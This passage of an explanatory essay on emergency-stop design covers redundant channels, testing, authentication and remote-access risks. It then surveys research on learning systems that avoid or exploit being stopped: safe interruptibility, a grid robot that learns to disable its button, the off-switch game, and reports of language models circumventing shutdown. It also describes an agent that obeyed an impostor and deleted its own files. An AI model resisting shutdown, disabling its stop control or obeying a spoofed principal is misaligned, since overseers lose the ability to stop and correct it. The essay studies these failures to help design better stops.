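| Two-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0194 | 0.005 |
| Two-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.005 |

With shared failures, the second channel in the one-of-two arrangement makes the stop about 17 times as reliable, rather than 100 times. A third or fourth identical channel would add little, because most of the remaining failures are shared. Making the channels different is more useful. For example, one could command the brakes through software while the other releases them through a plain electrical circuit.

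The smoke experiment shows that people's decisions to act can be far from independent. If three participants had decided independently, each as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, at least one would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent, of the groups. Someone did so in only 38 percent. Similarly, when a dozen people pass a stop button, the chance that at least one of them will press it is much lower than if they acted independently.

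The best arrangement depends on how harmful a spurious stop is. On a conveyor belt, a spurious stop is mostly an annoyance, and one-of-two is cheap and reliable. For a car that receives one real stop command a year, two-of-three misses about 0.0002 more commands a year than one-of-two but avoids 0.19 spurious stops. Two-of-three is therefore safer if a spurious stop does more than about a thousandth of the harm of a missed command, as it easily does on a motorway. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, it would reduce spurious stops from 195 a year to five.

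Voting is harder when the response depends on the situation. Three channels can reach a majority on whether to stop because there are only two answers. But if each channel also assesses the road separately, one may choose the lay-by, another the lane and the third the next exit, which leaves no majority. The designer needs a rule for that case, such as braking gently in the lane. The car will follow this rule most often when its channels disagree about the surroundings, so the rule should get as much testing as any planned response.

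### Finding failures before they matter

A broken stop channel can go unnoticed for years because nobody uses it. Routine tests limit how long such a failure can last. If a channel fails silently at a rate of *λ* a year and someone tests it every *T* years, it will be broken for about *λT*/2 of the time, as long as *λT* is small. A channel that fails silently once in 50 years and has a yearly test therefore has a 1 percent chance of being broken when someone needs it. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.08 percent. After ten years without a test, the chance is about 18 percent.

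The test has to check each channel separately. If either of two channels can stop the machine, a successful stop proves only that at least one works. The other could have failed since the last test, or never worked at all. Preferably, a different person should test each channel, because a technician who misunderstands the procedure will make the same mistake on both.

Tests also carry risks. A technician may disable a channel to work on it and forget to restore it. A robotaxi can test its brakes at the depot before each shift, but a patient can't safely test stopping a heart pump that might not restart. For such devices, doctors have to rely on tests before implantation and on a spare controller.

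The people in the stop channel need testing too. During a power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers learned that a robotaxi company's emergency line could keep them on hold. A drill with a few hundred simulated calls would probably have revealed the problem beforehand.

### A stop anyone can trigger

On 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast the emergency stop signal on a Polish railway radio channel and halted more than 20 trains near Szczecin. The old radio system could not check who sent the signal, so the trains braked as designed. Nobody was hurt, but a false stop in the wrong place can be much more dangerous. In 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely cut the drive to a Jeep's wheels on a motorway while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment was driving. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

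A legitimate remote connection can create the same exposure. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't interfere. The Dutch bus, made by VDL, couldn't receive software updates remotely. The Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could receive them, and Yutong also had remote access to the system that controlled the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, though not steer it. Ruter found no evidence that anyone had done so, and Yutong said it followed the law wherever its buses ran.

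Ruter chose to keep the buses and restrict the connection. It planned to set tougher security requirements for future purchases and to add a way to inspect updates before they reached a bus. It could also disconnect a bus from the network. But disconnecting everything would be a poor general policy, because manufacturers use the same kind of link to repair faults. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature and updated their software remotely, without taking any off the road.

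An even simpler weakness is that an AI agent may have no reliable way to check who is giving an order. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges. If the agent had been running equipment, the same trick could have stopped that too.

The obvious defence is authentication, which means making the sender prove who they are. For a remote command, the machine can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second. People take longer to prove their identity, and a control that makes a firefighter find a password before stopping a car that is rolling towards a hose crew is effectively useless.

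A physical button on the machine avoids much of this problem because, although anyone can press it, they have to be there in person and can't stop many machines at once. It can do without a password as long as it stops only that machine and does so in a way that a prank wouldn't injure anyone. A remote command needs stronger proof that it is authorized the more machines it can reach. For a whole fleet, the company could require two people to approve a stop and have the cars stop in batches, so that someone could notice a false command before it reached all of them.

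Requiring two people to approve a stop has the same weakness as two-of-two voting, because either person's absence blocks the command. If each of them is unavailable one time in 100, the company will fail to send about 2 percent of the necessary commands on time. It would be better to authorise three people and let any two of them approve. The company should also be able to prepare the command while it waits for the second approval.

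Protecting a machine after it has stopped involves the same compromise. After the Lac-Mégantic disaster, Canada required railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel. These rules make it harder for a stranger to move a parked train. But on the night of the disaster, firefighters needed to get into the cab quickly to deal with a burning locomotive. They also needed someone to tell them that the air brakes depended on the engine they were about to switch off.

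## Could a learning system come to avoid or exploit being stopped?

Locks and digital signatures protect a stop control from people, but if the machine learns, its designers also have to consider how being stopped changes what it learns. This mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A stop usually interrupts the reward, so the system may gradually learn behaviour that makes stops rarer, even if it has no representation of the stop control.

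### A robot that stays out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it receives no reward. Ignoring the trip out, the average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the staff only meant to keep it dry.

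A robotaxi that learned from its fares in the same way might come to avoid the streets where supervisors stop it most often, or favour streets where they notice less because the connection is poor.

A system can also have an incentive to be stopped. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every minute it is late, and the clock pauses whenever someone presses the stop button. A robot that is running late then gains by provoking a stop, perhaps by driving too close to people.

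One early proposal was to compensate the system for each interruption. If the warehouse robot receives a reward of *c* for every outing that rain interrupts, outdoor work yields 0.5 + 0.5*c* on average, which is more than sorting yields when *c* is above 0.2. But if *c* is above 1, the robot gets more reward for being carried in from the rain than for working. Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix* that it is hard to calculate the right amount for a real task and to attach it to the right situations.

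Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. A car company that deleted every trip on which a supervisor pressed the button would lose many of its examples of the car making mistakes.

Stops can also distort learning in a system that doesn't use rewards. Suppose an adaptive insulin pump has no record that its wearer disconnected it for two hours to go swimming. Glucose rises, the algorithm raises its estimate of how much insulin the wearer needs, and the next doses are too large.

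### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's behaviour, not as part of the task. During the interruption, the system follows a separate "interruption policy", which might halt all motion or move a robot away from a cliff edge. The policy could also drive a vehicle to a lay-by, so the idea isn't limited to simple stops.

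By their definition, a learning system is safely interruptible if the bias from repeated interruptions disappears over time, so that its own choices approach those that would be best if it were never interrupted again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside, however often rain led people to interrupt it.

Whether a system meets it depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules that keep a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. After an action has earned a reward *r* and led to a new situation, both rules move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

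- Q-learning's target is *r* + *γ* × (the value of the best action in the new situation).
- Sarsa's target is *r* + *γ* × (the value of the action the system actually takes there).

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. A person makes the robot stand still on half its outings. If we ignore *γ*, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because it uses the value of the best action even when the robot is made to stand still. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.5, because it averages over what the robot actually does. If sorting inside is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

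Orseau and Armstrong prove the general result and show that a small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the modified rule updates its table with an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the forced action. However, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes another version of Sarsa that ignores an override of its current action but takes later overrides into account, and this version tries to disable the off-switch.

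The proof assumes conditions that are hard to meet on a road. The system must be able to get from any situation to any other, so no mistake can be irreparable. It must also keep trying every action in every situation, including those in which people always interrupt it. The proof therefore lets the system ignore a share of stop commands that shrinks towards zero. Under the slowest version of one schedule in the proof, the system would still ignore about 7 percent of stop commands after a million steps. That may be acceptable in a simulation but not in traffic. A designer can make a real car obey every command, but then the proof no longer guarantees that the car will learn well in places where people usually stop it.

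A system that behaves as if nobody will ever stop it again also makes no preparations for a stop, which is a drawback in safety-critical machines. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, when the system should put its work in order beforehand. A car has to be ready to be stopped at any moment, so its designers can't rely on this kind of learning to keep an escape route available.

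### Moving the interrupted machine into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison try to keep the loss of reward out of the system's data. When someone presses the button, the physical robot halts or goes under remote control, while its software gets sensor readings from a simulation in which the robot is still working and receiving reward.

They tested this on a small grid, where a robot earned 10 points for each step in a goal square and lost 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around and occasionally pressed a button that moved the robot away from the goal. The robot could disable the button by getting to it first. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps.

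| Arrangement | Reward credited | Did the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the simulation | 9,967 | No |

The last score includes reward for imaginary work, since the robot spent 263 steps away from the goal.

The third result seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong, because this robot used Q-learning. The likely explanation is that when the person moved the robot to another square, the software recorded the move as a result of the robot's own last action, so the loss became part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong's result depends on recording the interruption as a different action. Engineers therefore have to check how the training data represent a stop, as well as choose a suitable learning rule.

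Coming back from the simulation is the difficult part, because the robot is suddenly far from the goal and loses reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore let a copy, with its learning switched off, steer the real robot back while the original continues in the simulation. The original returns only once the copy has reached the most rewarding state seen so far. In one variant of the grid, the robot learned to disable the button every time when this step was left out, but not when it was included.

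Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that the method always works. It fails if the system can inspect or change the code that redirects its sensors. The simulation must also be about as hard as reality, because the system may learn to get itself interrupted if the simulation is easier. Simulating a grid of squares is simple, but it would be extremely difficult to reproduce a busy junction at the moment someone presses the button.

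The second line of the table suggests an easier answer for most vehicles and devices. The robot that had finished training never touched the button, although it lost a great deal of reward to interruptions. A manufacturer can similarly end a controller's training before release, so that stops in service don't change it. But the problem can return if the company trains the next version on data collected on the road.

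### The off-switch game

A different approach is to give the machine a reason to accept a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine whose only aim is to benefit a person, but which is uncertain what would do so. The machine can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

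Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Pressing the switch gives the machine useful information, and a machine with this aim has no reason to prevent it.

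The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. That is 4.6 at an error rate of 10 percent and zero at about 43 percent, when the machine would do equally well by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which errors do less damage, because people make them less often when more is at stake.

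Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the machine puts the chance that the action is good at 0.99, when it is really 0.6.

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Person's error rate | Estimated value of acting | Estimated value of deferring | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | −2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 10% | −2 | 4.6 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.7 | 8.9 | Act |

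In the last line the machine bypasses the person, which actually scores 6.6 points lower on average than deferring. With an error rate of 10 percent, the machine defers only while its estimate is below about 95 percent. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, where the machine learns the person's preferences from their choices. They find that when the person sometimes errs, the machine can gain by deferring only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

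Making a machine as uncertain as possible about what a person wants is not a good way to stop it from resisting shutdown, because it would then be too indecisive to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They model shutdown as a game that covers only one decision, and the off switch is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If the machine had other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning more from them and then deciding what to do.

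Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch in a driverless car taking the child to preschool. That is sensible, but the car's designer or the child's parents should make that judgement before the journey. If the car estimates its passengers' competence as it drives, it may rate a frightened adult who presses the button for a good reason as little more competent than a toddler.

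### Absolute priority for the stop command

In the off-switch game, whether the machine obeys a stop command depends on its estimates. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want a stop command to outweigh every task, regardless of those estimates.

An ordinary bonus for obeying can't guarantee that a system will obey a stop command. Suppose a car scores 100 points for obeying the command and 10 for each completed ride. It scores more by disobeying if that lets it complete at least eleven more rides. A larger bonus only raises the number of rides required, and an infinite one gives every obedient option the same score, so the car can't use the score to choose good driving over bad.

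Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option two scores, one for complying with the current command and one for the task. The machine compares task scores only when compliance scores tie, so an option that scores (1, 0) beats one that scores (0, 1,000,000). When nobody has ordered a stop, staying on scores 1 for compliance, so the machine doesn't gain by causing a stop either. They recommend building this ordering in, because a system that had to learn it from examples might instead learn whichever answer was more common. They leave its implementation for future work.

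The proposal also requires that a stop command be safe to obey, meaning that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". Its example is an autopilot with a qualified pilot beside it. But Air France 447 crashed after its autopilot disconnected with two qualified pilots at the controls, so having a qualified pilot present isn't enough to meet the condition. Perez takes the condition as an admission that nobody can assure a stop from inside the machine, and argues for outside layers of protection that don't need the machine's cooperation.

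A written instruction to obey a shutdown doesn't guarantee that a system will put it ahead of its task. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading language models kept working after a shutdown instruction or circumvented the shutdown mechanism, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that clearer instructions often reduced this behavior and sometimes eliminated it. Those models could read about the shutdown and run commands on the computer that was meant to carry it out. The controller of an insulin pump or a car's braking system normally does neither, so the tests are weak evidence of how today's vehicles and devices respond to a stop. They would be much more relevant to a vehicle driven by a language model.

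### Who decides when to stop?

Giving obedience absolute priority over the task is easiest when only one action counts as obeying. In a context-sensitive design, a car can obey by heading for a nearby lay-by or a more distant one. Both options get the full score for obedience, so the task score decides between them, and a car that earns fares while it moves will choose the distant lay-by.

The difficulty is worse if the system that tends to continue also assesses the danger of stopping. Suppose one neural network both drives the car and estimates how close the traffic behind is, and its training rewards completed trips. Any change to the network that makes stopping look slightly more dangerous also makes the trip slightly more likely to finish, so training may favour it. There would then always be a reason, often a true one, to delay stopping.

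The remedy is to take the decision away from the controller being stopped. A separate, simpler component receives the command, chooses the response from a short table, runs the timer that limits the delay and directly controls the brakes. It doesn't learn in service, and the main controller can't change its settings. *Human Control* (2023) presents a formal model that likewise separates a system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself and allows a command to override that decision. Runtime assurance already uses a separate monitor of this kind, so the hardware needn't be new.

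Giving priority to the handover also makes the rule clearer. When a stop command arrives, the main controller only has to give up control, which it can do immediately on any road. Another component, which gets no reward from the choice, makes the harder decision about where to stop.

The time limit caps what the main controller could gain from any remaining influence. If each of four daily stops can be delayed by at most 30 seconds, the car can gain no more than two minutes of driving a day.

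Separation has drawbacks. The new component needs at least some sensors of its own, such as a rear-facing radar, because if it relies on the main controller's list of nearby vehicles, the same network still influences the decision. It will also make cruder choices than the main controller could, and will sometimes brake in the lane when a usable shoulder is just out of its range. It can still be wrong, and with the same information as the software in Cruise's car, it would probably have pulled over too.

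Separation also doesn't stop the main controller from choosing where the car is when the command arrives. If the table lets a car continue through a tunnel before stopping, a car that still loses fares when it is stopped may learn to prefer routes with tunnels, much as the warehouse robot preferred to stay indoors. Engineers can test for this by training a second version in simulation without any stops and comparing the routes. If the version trained with stops spends noticeably more time in places where stopping is slow, it has learned the bias, and the company should correct it before the car carries passengers.
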